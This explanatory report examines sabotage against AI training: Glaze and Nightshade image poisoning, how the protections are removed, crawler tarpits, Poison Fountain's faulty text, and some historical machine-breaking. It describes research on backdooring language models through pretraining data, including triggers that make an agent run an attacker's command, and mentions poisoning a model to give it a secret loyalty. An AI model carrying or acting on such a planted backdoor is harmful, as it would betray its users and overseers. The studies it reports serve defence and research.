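Image models learn from pictures paired with captions, most of which developers took from the web. LAION-5B, a public collection used for several well-known models, has 5 billion images from 3 billion web pages, and its compilers didn't filter out copyrighted work (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, *Glaze*, 2023). Anyone can then fine-tune a free model (train it a little further) on as few as 20 works by a single artist, in less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. A Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and put it online.

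Shan and colleagues also surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists. Of the artists, 97% expected AI mimicry to make some artists' jobs less secure. More than 95% posted their work online, and about half of those expected to post less or had already cut back, although many of them find customers through online samples. Many objected mainly to developers taking their work without permission or payment. One wrote that they would have no problem with AI art if developers asked and paid. The survey spread through artists' professional networks, so people already worried about AI were probably more likely to answer it.

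Artists can ask AI developers not to train on their work by joining an opt-out list or putting a notice on a website, but neither stops a crawler. Nightshade's developers, quoted by MediaNama (2024), say that model trainers have disregarded such lists before and that nobody can reliably identify which trainers did so.

Lawsuits are slow. According to the University of Cambridge, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in 2023 and was still fighting it in a British court in June 2025, the month Disney and Universal sued another image company, Midjourney. Copyright also generally protects particular works, not the style that a mimic copies. Brown Political Review points out that even a stronger law might reach only the large companies, because individuals can collect pictures and build their own models at home.

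### Is it an attack?

The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* calls Nightshade "a poison attack" and advises artists not to label treated pictures, because developers would then filter them out. According to Cult of Mac, the makers describe Glaze as "defensive" and Nightshade as "offensive". Breen's *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* reports that some critics liken Nightshade to illegal hacking. OpenAI has said it is working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse", according to Wikiwand's *Draft:Glaze (software)*.

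Security researchers use the word "attack" for almost any attempt to make a system misbehave, so the term isn't very informative here. They also use it for copying an artist's style or removing the protection from a picture.

An artist who uses either tool alters only her own picture, and nobody has to download it. The Week's *Nightshade* reports that Zhao compares this to "putting hot sauce in your lunch" so that colleagues won't steal it from the office fridge.

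The hot sauce comparison works well for Glaze, which mainly affects someone trying to copy that artist. It works less well for Nightshade, because hot sauce burns only the thief, while a corrupted model would also fail its users, most of whom had no part in taking the images. Some countries let researchers copy published pictures for analysis, so a treated picture could also spoil lawful work. When the treatment is kept secret, even a developer willing to skip the picture can't tell that it is poisoned.

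Still, altering one's own images is very different from breaking into a network, and no court appears to have found an artist liable for it. It would be much harder to defend someone who mass-produced poisoned pictures just to break a model, or who sold them to a developer as clean training data.

### How a small change misleads a model

Before an image model uses a picture, a program called a feature extractor turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, called features, which capture things like shape, colour and texture. Scientific American compares the result to a map on which related things are close together. In training, the model learns which words go with which parts of the map.

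People and feature extractors judge similarity differently. Thousands of tiny pixel changes can move a picture a long way on the map while a person sees, at most, a faint texture. Both tools search for such a change by solving nearly the same problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\, F(a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert < p$$

- $x$ is the artist's original picture.
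- $\delta$ is the change to its pixels, so $x+\delta$ is the picture she posts.
- $F$ is the feature extractor.
- $a$ is a guide picture, whose features the tool tries to match.
- $D$ is the distance between two lists of features.
- $\lVert \delta \rVert$ is how visible the change is, and $p$ is the most the tool allows.

The tools use the formula to find the change that brings the artist's picture as close as possible to the guide picture on the model's map without becoming too visible. They measure visibility with LPIPS, a score meant to track how different two pictures look to people, and penalize changes that exceed a limit. If the limit is 0.07 and a change scores 0.09, the program adds 0.02 times a chosen weight to the distance it is minimizing. It adjusts the pixels slightly, recalculates and repeats, 500 times in the published tests.

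Glaze makes its guide picture from the artist's own work. In the University of Chicago team's example, a realistic charcoal portrait, Glaze first picks a style fairly far from the artist's on the map, such as Jackson Pollock's abstract painting. It then generates a copy of the portrait in that style to use as the guide. Both pictures show the same face in the same position, so they differ mostly in style, and Glaze can use the small amount of visible change it is allowed to alter the style. A mimic who fine-tunes a model on the treated portraits should get something more abstract than the artist's own work.

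Glaze's makers tested it on the work of four working artists whose styles Stable Diffusion was trained to copy. Artists who rated the results judged the protection successful about 94% of the time, compared with about 5% for unprotected pictures. It still succeeded 87% of the time when the artist had treated only a quarter of her online work.

### A dog that becomes a cat

Glaze affects a model that someone fine-tunes on one artist's pictures, while Nightshade targets the base model that everybody uses. That model may have learned from hundreds of millions of images, too many for anyone to poison a large share. But Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, noticed that an attacker only has to outweigh the clean images of one concept, and most concepts have relatively few. In one training set of 600 million images, more than 92% of concepts each appeared in the captions of fewer than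 240,000.

The crudest way to spoil training is to post pictures of cats captioned "dog". That worked in tests with 500 to 1,000 pictures, but software that checks whether captions match pictures caught about nine in ten of them. To avoid this mismatch, Nightshade starts with pictures of dogs captioned "dog" and subtly alters them so that they still look like dogs to people but teach a model to associate the word with cats.

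It starts with dog photographs whose captions are plainly about dogs. It then uses an image model to produce pictures of typical cats as guides, and alters each dog photograph until its features resemble a cat's.

Real feature lists are long, but suppose they had only two numbers, with a typical dog at (9, 1) and a typical cat at (1, 9), about 11.3 apart. Nightshade might move the dog photograph to (2, 8), only 1.4 from the cat, though it still looks like a dog to a person and is still captioned "dog". After training on enough of these images, the model links the word "dog" to the area around (2, 8), so it produces a cat when someone asks for a dog.

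Ordinary photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, so they change the model in slightly different ways. The poisoned ones all shift it towards the same typical cat, so each has more influence than an ordinary photograph.

### How Nightshade did in the laboratory

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned images and updated three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new images each. They targeted 91 kinds of object and 30 art styles, then prompted the poisoned models for pictures of them. They used an image classifier and 185 people to judge the results.

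After training on 50 poisoned samples of a concept, the models drew the wrong thing 70–80% of the time, and after 200, more than 84% of the time. Clean models made such mistakes less than 8% of the time. The pictures that still showed the right thing often had serious flaws, such as a dog with six legs, and after 50 samples people rated only a fifth of them as usable.

The damage spread to related words, so a user couldn't avoid it by asking for a "puppy" or a "husky". These are the failure rates for Stable Diffusion XL, grouped by distance on the model's map of words:

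| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Under 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The result in the last row is no worse than a clean model's. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 samples each did much wider damage, and the model then drew even unrelated things badly.

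An artist can't know which model will be trained on her picture, so the researchers also tested poisoned images made with one model on a different one. With 200 samples, the attack succeeded 72–90% of the time, compared with 87–96% when the models matched. A model poisoned with 500 samples still failed 84% of the time after training on 200,000 more clean images.

These results are strong, but the models were trained on far fewer new images than a commercial developer would use. About 0.1% of captions in the 600-million-image collection mention dogs. At that rate, an update of 100,000 images would include only about 100 captioned "dog", so 100 poisoned dog images would equal the number of clean ones. In the 250-concept test, the 25,000 poisoned images made up a fifth of the update. Poisoning a bigger update would probably take many more.

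When a model was trained from scratch, the researchers found that the number of poisoned images had to equal about 2% of the clean images related to a concept. The full collection has about 600,000 images captioned "dog", so an attacker would need about 12,000 poisoned ones, and more if related images such as those of puppies and hounds are counted. A large group of artists could produce that many, but one artist's portfolio would fall far short.

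### Removing the protection

An artist has to choose her protection before she posts a picture, but whoever downloads it can try one way of removing the protection after another, including methods invented after she posted it. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters for Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth.

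The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and tried four ways of defeating the protection. They then showed people pairs of pictures, one from a model trained on an artist's protected art and one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art, and asked which was better or closer to the artist's style. People would choose each picture about half the time if protection made no difference, and would almost never choose the one from the model trained on protected art if it worked perfectly.

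The best method was noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to a picture and then redraws it with an ordinary image-enlarging model. Its median score was above 40% against all three tools. Even when nobody tried to defeat it, Glaze did worse than its makers had reported. People preferred the picture from the Glaze-protected art 30% of the time, whereas the makers' figures implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attributed this to small differences in the fine-tuning software, which an artist can't control.

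The judges were paid online workers, because most artists the researchers approached didn't want to help expose weaknesses in the tools. A professional might have spotted flaws the workers missed, though people who buy pictures are often amateurs too. The sample of ten artists was also small, and the protection varied greatly between them. None of these tests involved Nightshade.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) targeted Nightshade in *LightShed*. Because anyone can download Nightshade and similar tools, they were able to make their own treated pictures and train a program to recognise and remove the changes. It flagged 99.98% of Nightshade images and none of the clean ones. The filters that Nightshade's makers had tested caught fewer than half of the poisoned images and flagged a tenth of the clean ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion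 Models* (2025) notes that Glaze's changes follow patterns that recur from picture to picture, which such programs can learn.

If LightShed worked as well on the open web as in tests, an attacker who needed to get 12,000 poisoned images of dogs past it would have to post about 60 million. Such performance is far from certain, because LightShed was trained on images altered by known tools, and a new version of a tool might leave different traces.

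Newer work suggests that removing the noise may not require specialised software. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) prompted general image models to do it, using 19 Van Gogh paintings protected by Mist. When a model was trained on the protected paintings, a classifier ranked Van Gogh among its top three guesses for only 1.3% of the pictures it produced. After the researchers cleaned the paintings with FLUX, an openly available model, the figure was 74.6%.

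LightShed did poorly on Mist in the same study, so its success against Nightshade doesn't carry over to every tool. But the user study behind that comparison was small, with 15 people in one part and six in the other. Participants didn't reliably rate pictures made from Mist-protected images as worse than those made from clean ones, and it is hard to measure how well a protection has been removed when it made little visible difference. Pleimling and colleagues didn't test Glaze or Nightshade, but Glaze would probably be vulnerable too, since it and Mist both mislead the feature extractor and noisy upscaling worked against both.

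### The makers' reply

Glaze's makers, a team at the University of Chicago, have never promised permanent protection. They disputed the first removal method, IMPRESS, in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which reported that their own tests had found several limitations in it. They accepted more of what Hönig and colleagues found, confirming on Glaze's website that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. They released version 2.1 to resist this method. Nicholas Carlini, one of Hönig's co-authors, said the new version was still inadequate, according to Wikiwand.

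They also argued that noisy upscaling destroys part of what the mimic wants. The upscaling model can only approximate detail that the noise has covered, so brushwork and texture disappear along with the protection. They found the loss worst in faces, textured art and high-contrast work. The argument is reasonable for oil painters but weaker for artists who draw cartoons in flat colours, and the makers say such styles are more vulnerable.

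The deeper disagreement is about whether weak protection is better than none. Glaze's makers compare it to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though criminals keep getting past them. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust the tool will post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

The comparison with antivirus software is flawed because updating Glaze can't protect pictures that people have already downloaded. Artists who would post their work anyway still lose little by using Glaze, apart from some time and a slight change to the picture, but it isn't reliable enough to be a reason to post.

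### Protecting an artist, damaging a model and raising the price

Glaze can sometimes protect an individual artist from casual mimics, because many people who copy a style for fun won't bother to remove its alterations from the pictures first. It offers little protection against a determined mimic, or for a style that the base model already knows, such as Van Gogh's. Older unprotected pictures online also make mimicry easier. Results vary so much between artists that nobody can promise a particular artist that she is safe, and she has no good way to check.

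The claim that artists can damage a large model is based on laboratory tests. When Nightshade became public in October 2023, MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* said it could make models "break in chaotic and unpredictable ways". Zhao said attackers would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real harm to the largest models, according to a copy of the article on AIPressRoom. Vitaly Shmatikov, a computer scientist at Cornell, said at the time that researchers had not yet seen such attacks in the wild.

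Three years later, nobody has publicly documented Nightshade damaging a deployed commercial model. The LightShed team puts downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at more than 8.8 million, but that figure doesn't measure how many pictures have been poisoned, and a poisoned picture has no effect until a developer collects it and trains on it. Shan told The Markup (2023) that Nightshade does nothing about pictures already in a training set. Developers can also test a new model before release and go back to an older one if it draws cats when asked for dogs. They might not disclose such a failure, so some damage may have gone unreported, though lasting damage to a popular product would be harder to hide.

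Nightshade's makers emphasise that the tool is meant "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", as quoted by MediaNama, so that paying artists becomes more attractive. The poison only has to make developers check their images, even if it never ruins a model. According to *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025), cleaning every image in a large dataset takes a lot of computing.

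The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of chip time to train and cost around $600,000. If cleaning took one second per image on the same chips, 600 million images would need about 167,000 hours and cost roughly $670,000. That would more than double the bill for a small developer, but add little for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars training a model. The cost may also be falling. The same 2025 paper describes a feature extractor trained to resist such changes, which neutralised Nightshade in its developers' tests without anyone cleaning the images one by one.

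Detection could still help artists. Shan and colleagues point out that a developer who finds Nightshade in a picture may leave the picture out of the training data, which is what the artist wanted. A tool like LightShed makes that easy, but it also lets the developer clean the picture and train on it anyway. Nobody appears to have shown that any AI company has bought a licence because of Nightshade.

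## Poisoned text and traps for web crawlers

Website owners can try to poison language models, as Nightshade's users try to poison image models, by serving bad material to the crawlers that collect training data. Some only want crawlers to leave their sites alone, while others want to damage the models.

### From web page to language model

A crawler downloads a page, finds the links on it and downloads the pages they lead to. AI companies run their own crawlers, and many developers also use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

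Most raw pages make poor training text, so developers filter them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Software extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, discards anything that doesn't look like normal writing, and removes near-duplicates. Some developers also use a small model to score each page's quality. The researchers ran a sample of raw pages through three published sets of filters, which kept 15%, 9% and 0.2% of the pages. These rates were low partly because most of the pages weren't in English.

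During pretraining, the language model learns to predict the next token in the remaining text. Later, during post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, using smaller datasets that they usually assemble privately. Protesters can waste a crawler's time at the start of this process, or try to get false text through the filters and into pretraining. An outsider has much less chance of reaching the post-training data.

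Many site owners have a practical complaint about crawlers, and some may set traps just to keep their sites running. They can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, some companies ignore or get around the file, and their crawlers' names often change. Anthropic's crawler hit the repair site iFixit more than a million times in a day. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) reports that excessive crawler traffic can cripple a small server and that limiting the rate of requests no longer handles the volume.

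### Mazes without an exit

Nepenthes, named after a carnivorous plant, is a free program released in January 2025 by a coder using the pseudonym Aaron B. It serves pages that load very slowly and link only to more such pages, which it generates as the crawler requests them. It chooses each word based on which words tend to follow the previous ones in a sample text, so short phrases look normal but the page makes no sense.

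Aaron B wanted to do more than protect a website. They told 404 Media that boycotts and voting no longer worked and that people had to start "causing real pain to those above". The program's web page calls it deliberately malicious and describes an "offensive" use, for people who have spare computing power and want to waste AI companies' resources. Aaron B was less sure that it would work. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* includes the line "Let's fight back, even if it's not successful."

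Iocaine, a similar trap from the same month, sits in front of a real website and answers suspected crawlers in its place. Its pages contain titles and links but no articles, which makes them easy to generate. Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler into their own copy of Iocaine and into an ordinary site with pages of the same size and the same number of links. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine it found more than four new addresses per request, and it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests.

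A company can stop its crawler in the same way, by limiting how many pages it takes from one site. Someone who claimed to run an AI company said online that such traps were easy to avoid. Aaron B replied that even Google hadn't learned to avoid them, citing several million log entries. Both could be right, because a company that sends out billions of requests may not notice a few million wasted ones. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, counted more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers in March 2025. A trap that absorbed a million of them would have wasted 0.002% of one day's requests.

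Traps also burden the site owner, whose server has to produce and send every page the crawler takes. In *How to block and confuse AI crawlers with nepenthes and fail2ban*, the owner of a small server describes abandoning Nepenthes because the maze attracted hundreds of requests a second. At 200 a second, that would be about 17 million a day. The owner compared the traffic to a DDoS attack.

Nobody knows how many sites use these traps. Ars Technica notes that owners are discouraged from announcing them, so that crawlers that ignore robots.txt face an unknown risk. The traps can also catch crawlers that follow the rules. Zhang and colleagues found that the public Nepenthes maze puts only its download folders off limits to crawlers.

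### Cloudflare's version

AI Labyrinth is a commercial product that uses a similar idea. When Cloudflare detects a crawler misbehaving on a customer's site, it adds hidden links that lead to decoy pages written by AI. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that blocking a crawler warns its operator, who then changes tactics, whereas a decoy may go unnoticed.

Cloudflare's tool differs from Nepenthes mainly in the text it feeds crawlers. Cloudflare fills the decoy pages with real scientific facts unrelated to the customer's site, because it doesn't want to spread misinformation. The crawler's owner loses time and computing power but doesn't collect false training data from the decoys.

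Cloudflare also uses such pages to identify crawlers. It reasons that no person would go four links deep into them, so it treats any visitor that does as a bot and uses the record to recognise similar bots on other sites. This may harm an AI company more than the wasted requests do, since its crawler could end up blocked across much of the web.

AI Labyrinth is an optional feature available on Cloudflare's free plan. Cloudflare writes and stores the decoy pages in advance so that they don't slow the site down. It shows links to them only to suspected scrapers and tells search engines not to list them. Site owners who just want scrapers to leave them alone get most of the benefit of Nepenthes without serving the maze themselves.

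### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is openly hostile to AI itself. It came to public attention in January 2026, offering site owners a practically endless supply of faulty text and code to feed to crawlers. In a statement quoted by Futurism, its organisers wrote, "We agree with Geoffrey Hinton: machine intelligence is a threat to the human species." They added that they wanted "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of AI, has warned about its dangers, but the organisers' agreement with him doesn't mean he supports their methods.

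An anonymous person involved in Poison Fountain told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members worked for major US AI companies. The person argued that regulation couldn't stop a technology that had already spread around the world, and that "what's left is weapons". If the claim about the members is true, the project would be a rare case of AI workers secretly trying to damage their own industry. But the claim comes from a source with an obvious interest in making the project look important, and the project needs no inside access, since anyone with a website can serve bad text to crawlers.

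In the public record, this activity looks more like the work of a very small group. Zhang and colleagues studied the project's Reddit forum, which its developer created in February 2026. Through June, the developer wrote 54% of the posts whose author was known and 23% of the comments. The researchers also searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities interested in AI and found 3,312 that discussed a concrete action against AI. Only 151 of those were about data poisoning, not counting tools for altering images, and 64 were about crawler traps.

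Supporters see this kind of sabotage as part of a respectable tradition. An article on Stuff (2026) presents data poisoning as a modern form of civil disobedience, comparing it to the bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat, and to hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. Parks is a poor comparison because she acted openly, while Poison Fountain's backers are anonymous. The hotel workers are a closer one, though data poisoning would also harm ordinary users, as Nightshade would. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of collateral damage.

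### How much bad text gets through

AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl instead. In its six monthly collections from January to June 2026, they found 564 different documents from three sources that activists had announced on Reddit. The Nepenthes maze supplied 495, a blogger's home-made trap supplied 55, and Poison Fountain supplied 14, all from its developer's own service. The one independent site they checked that was serving Poison Fountain's material did not appear in the archive.

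They then searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. Among more than 443 million documents, they found one page from the Nepenthes maze, which described the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch". FineWeb's text ended in mid-2025, before Poison Fountain began, so the search could not have found Poison Fountain's text. That text may have reached private collections that outsiders can't inspect.

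The filters did well against the traps and much worse against the deliberate errors:

| Material tested | Share that passed the filters |
|---|---|
| Iocaine pages | 0–4% |
| Nepenthes pages | 2–7% |
| Poison Fountain text | 0.1–51%, depending on the filters |
| Poison Fountain code | 94% |
| Ordinary code from GitHub | 95% |

Three researchers checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found at least one error in 68% of them, such as backwards logic or an invented fact. The code filters let nearly all of the Poison Fountain code through because they test whether a file looks like a working program, not whether it does what it should. But these filters are designed for files from software collections such as GitHub, so the 94% figure applies only to code posted there and doesn't measure the chance that code on a protester's website will end up in a model.

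### The 250-document result

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which suggested that poisoning was much easier than previously thought. In it, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. The trigger was a particular phrase, and the behaviour was writing gibberish.

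The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's training text, then tested the models on 300 passages with and without the trigger. They measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the writing had clearly deteriorated. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger.

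The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The researchers gave each model about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The smallest model therefore read 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0035\% \qquad\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

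Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training text, often 0.1%. On that assumption the number of documents grows with the model:

| Model | Training text | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
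| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and was just as easy to backdoor. Researchers had expected the extra clean text to dilute the poison and make large models safer. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the clean text for a model of the same size also made little difference. Another likely reason is that the trigger phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary writing, so adding clean text gives the model almost no examples that contradict the planted documents.

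### Why protesters can't ruin a leading model this way

Comparing Common Crawl's 564 documents with the 250 in the experiment is misleading, because all 250 taught the model the same simple association. The pages from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain contain unrelated nonsense and many different mistakes, and nothing suggests that together they teach a model any single association.

Someone who wants to make a model worse at programming in general also has to compete with all the correct code in its training data. Dilution should matter here, as it did for Nightshade, which needed more poisoned images when there were more clean images of the same thing. The web was full of buggy code and false statements long before Poison Fountain, and developers have still built very capable models from it.

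A backdoor is of little use to a protester because it leaves the model good at everything else. A protester who wants people to give up on AI needs ordinary users to notice that it has become worse. A spy or a criminal wants the model to perform well, since it is then more likely to pass its tests and go into use. Anthropic mentions one use that might suit some site owners, who could put a trigger on their pages so that a model fails whenever it processes them. This would protect those pages but leave the model intact, and a developer who learned of the trigger could remove it from the text before it reaches the model.

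An experiment reported by AIhub (2025) comes closer to broad damage. Researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to spread harmful errors. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that is 2.6 million tokens, about six times the amount in the 250 documents but still a small amount for a determined group to write. However, the researchers put the text straight into the dataset, whereas a protester would first have to get it crawled and past the filters. The damage was also to only one subject.

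Anthropic makes a similar point about its own result, arguing that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any page into the training data, and that anyone who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer. It also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complicated behaviour. Earlier work had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or drop its safeguards than to make it produce gibberish.

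### Does a backdoor survive later training?

Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, they trained an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. This suggested that ordinary training might eventually remove such behaviour.

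A follow-up a year later was less reassuring. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into agents that operate a computer, using only clean data for the later stages. The poisoned text planted a backdoor that made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker, and the backdoor survived the later training. In the largest model, it worked in 93% of test cases with one kind of trigger and about 10% with another, where a case counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. Both figures were higher than for the smaller models.

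In the main experiments, the poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or 100 million tokens. That is about 240 times as much as in the 250-document study and far more than protesters are known to have placed. But Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts, down to 500,000 tokens, and the largest model still sometimes responded to the trigger. So post-training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, at least in models of this size.

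The same study suggests that attackers would struggle to make models useless this way. Even 100 million tokens of poison did no measurable harm to the general ability of 4-billion-parameter models. On standard tests after pretraining, the poisoned models averaged 58.5%, and the clean one 58.3%.

A patient attacker with a specific target has more to gain from these findings than a protest movement does. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers someone who gives an advanced AI system a secret loyalty and then uses it to seize power. Such an attacker would have no reason to issue a manifesto and would want nobody to suspect that the training data had been tampered with.

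### False answers from live search

Some apparent successes of data poisoning involve no training. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and summarise what they find, so a false page can affect an answer as soon as the search finds it. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and ranked himself first among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, that is far too quick to be the result of training, which takes weeks or months.

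In June 2026, members of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI spread a story that Donald Trump had died of rabies after the vice-president bit him. For a time, the AI summary on DuckDuckGo's search engine presented the story as true, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit took no action against the group, which had 46,000 followers, on the grounds that the posts were clearly satire.

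This method works best on questions that few reliable pages answer, such as who won a contest that never took place. It can embarrass an AI company quickly, and a false report about a medicine or an election could do harm before anyone noticed. But the model's weights stay the same, so the company can correct the answer by dropping the page or changing how it searches. The rabies story had apparently disappeared from DuckDuckGo's summaries by August.

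### Filtering as a defence

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the planted text first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the finished model. Artists who alter their pictures face the same disadvantage. But the developer's advantage depends on looking for the right thing, and common filters mostly check style and format.

The easiest improvement is to block known sources. All three sources that Zhang and colleagues traced to Common Crawl had been announced on Reddit, where developers could have read about them. Movements that want recruits have to advertise, which makes their material easier to exclude than a lone attacker's. But crawlers can still collect copies from sites that nobody has announced, and Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so developers can't just search for known passages.

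Developers can also check the content, for example by running a program or confirming that the functions it calls exist. This takes more computing than checking the format, and automatic reviewers are not yet dependable. When the researchers asked six language models to find the faulty Poison Fountain documents, the models' agreement with the human verdict ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the three human reviewers was 0.92. Better checks would also catch honest mistakes, so developers have a reason to build them even if Poison Fountain never reaches a model.

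## Earlier violence against technology and what it achieved

Most people who attacked earlier technologies did so in person, with hammers, fire or bombs, whereas someone who feeds junk text to a crawler never goes near the machines that train the model. The record of those earlier attacks is still the best available guide to what sabotage could do to AI, although AI differs from looms and mobile masts in important ways.

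### The Luddites and CLODO

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The political scientist Mauro Lubrano (2025), in *Stop the Machines*, begins his account of modern resistance to technology with them. Not all of them objected to new inventions. In Nottinghamshire they smashed knitting frames, a technology that had existed for about two centuries. The knitters complained that employers used the frames to make shoddy stockings with untrained, badly paid workers. In Yorkshire and Lancashire, Luddites attacked newer machines that did the work of skilled cloth finishers and weavers.

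Bands of men came at night, often after sending a threatening letter, and broke the machines with hammers. In the first year they destroyed perhaps 1,000 of the region's roughly 25,000 knitting frames. In April 1812 Luddites shot and killed William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813. In the last big attack, in 1816, Luddites wrecked a lace factory in Loughborough. Its owner continued the business in Devon.

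Some knitters won better pay for a time because employers feared attacks on their knitting frames. But the number of power looms in Britain rose from about 2,400 in 1813 to about 100,000 twenty years later.

CLODO, a French group whose initials stood for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers, claimed a series of fires and bombings between 1980 and 1983 at computer companies and a government computer centre, mostly around Toulouse. It destroyed equipment and files but injured nobody, and the police never caught its members. They said they worked with computers themselves and objected to computers being used to keep files on people and control them. If they did work with computers, CLODO is an early example of the insider sabotage that Veilleux-Lepage fears from disenchanted AI researchers.

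CLODO had no visible effect on the spread of computers. While it was active, France began giving households terminals for Minitel, an early online service, and several million were in use by the end of the 1980s.

### Kaczynski and attacks on individuals

Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, posted or planted 16 bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995. They killed three people and injured 23, according to *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026). His victims included academics, a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist. Kaczynski thought that technology was a single, self-sustaining system that enslaved even the people nominally in charge, and that reform therefore could not fix it.

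In 1995 Kaczynski got *The Washington Post* to publish his manifesto by threatening further bombings. His brother recognised the ideas and the phrasing, and the FBI arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. He died in prison in 2023.

He failed completely by his own standard, since personal computers and the web both reached the mass market during his campaign. His main legacy is the following he gained long after his arrest. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* quotes him as saying that only since 2011 had people been willing to spend substantial time on research for him.

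Individualists Tending to the Wild (ITS), which came out of this following, appeared in Mexico in 2011 and sent parcel bombs to nanotechnology researchers. Lubrano attributes the killing of a Mexican nanotechnology scientist that year to ITS, along with a parcel bomb delivered in 2017 to the home of Óscar Landerretche, the head of the Chilean copper company Codelco. ITS claimed 48 attacks before its activity declined. HSToday reports that the group has falsely taken credit for several murders in the United States, so its claims need independent evidence.

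Kaczynski repudiated ITS in 2012, and other extremists had discredited it by 2016. The group admitted it had no hope of winning and treated violence as an end in itself, so its failure to stop nanotechnology would not have persuaded it to give up.

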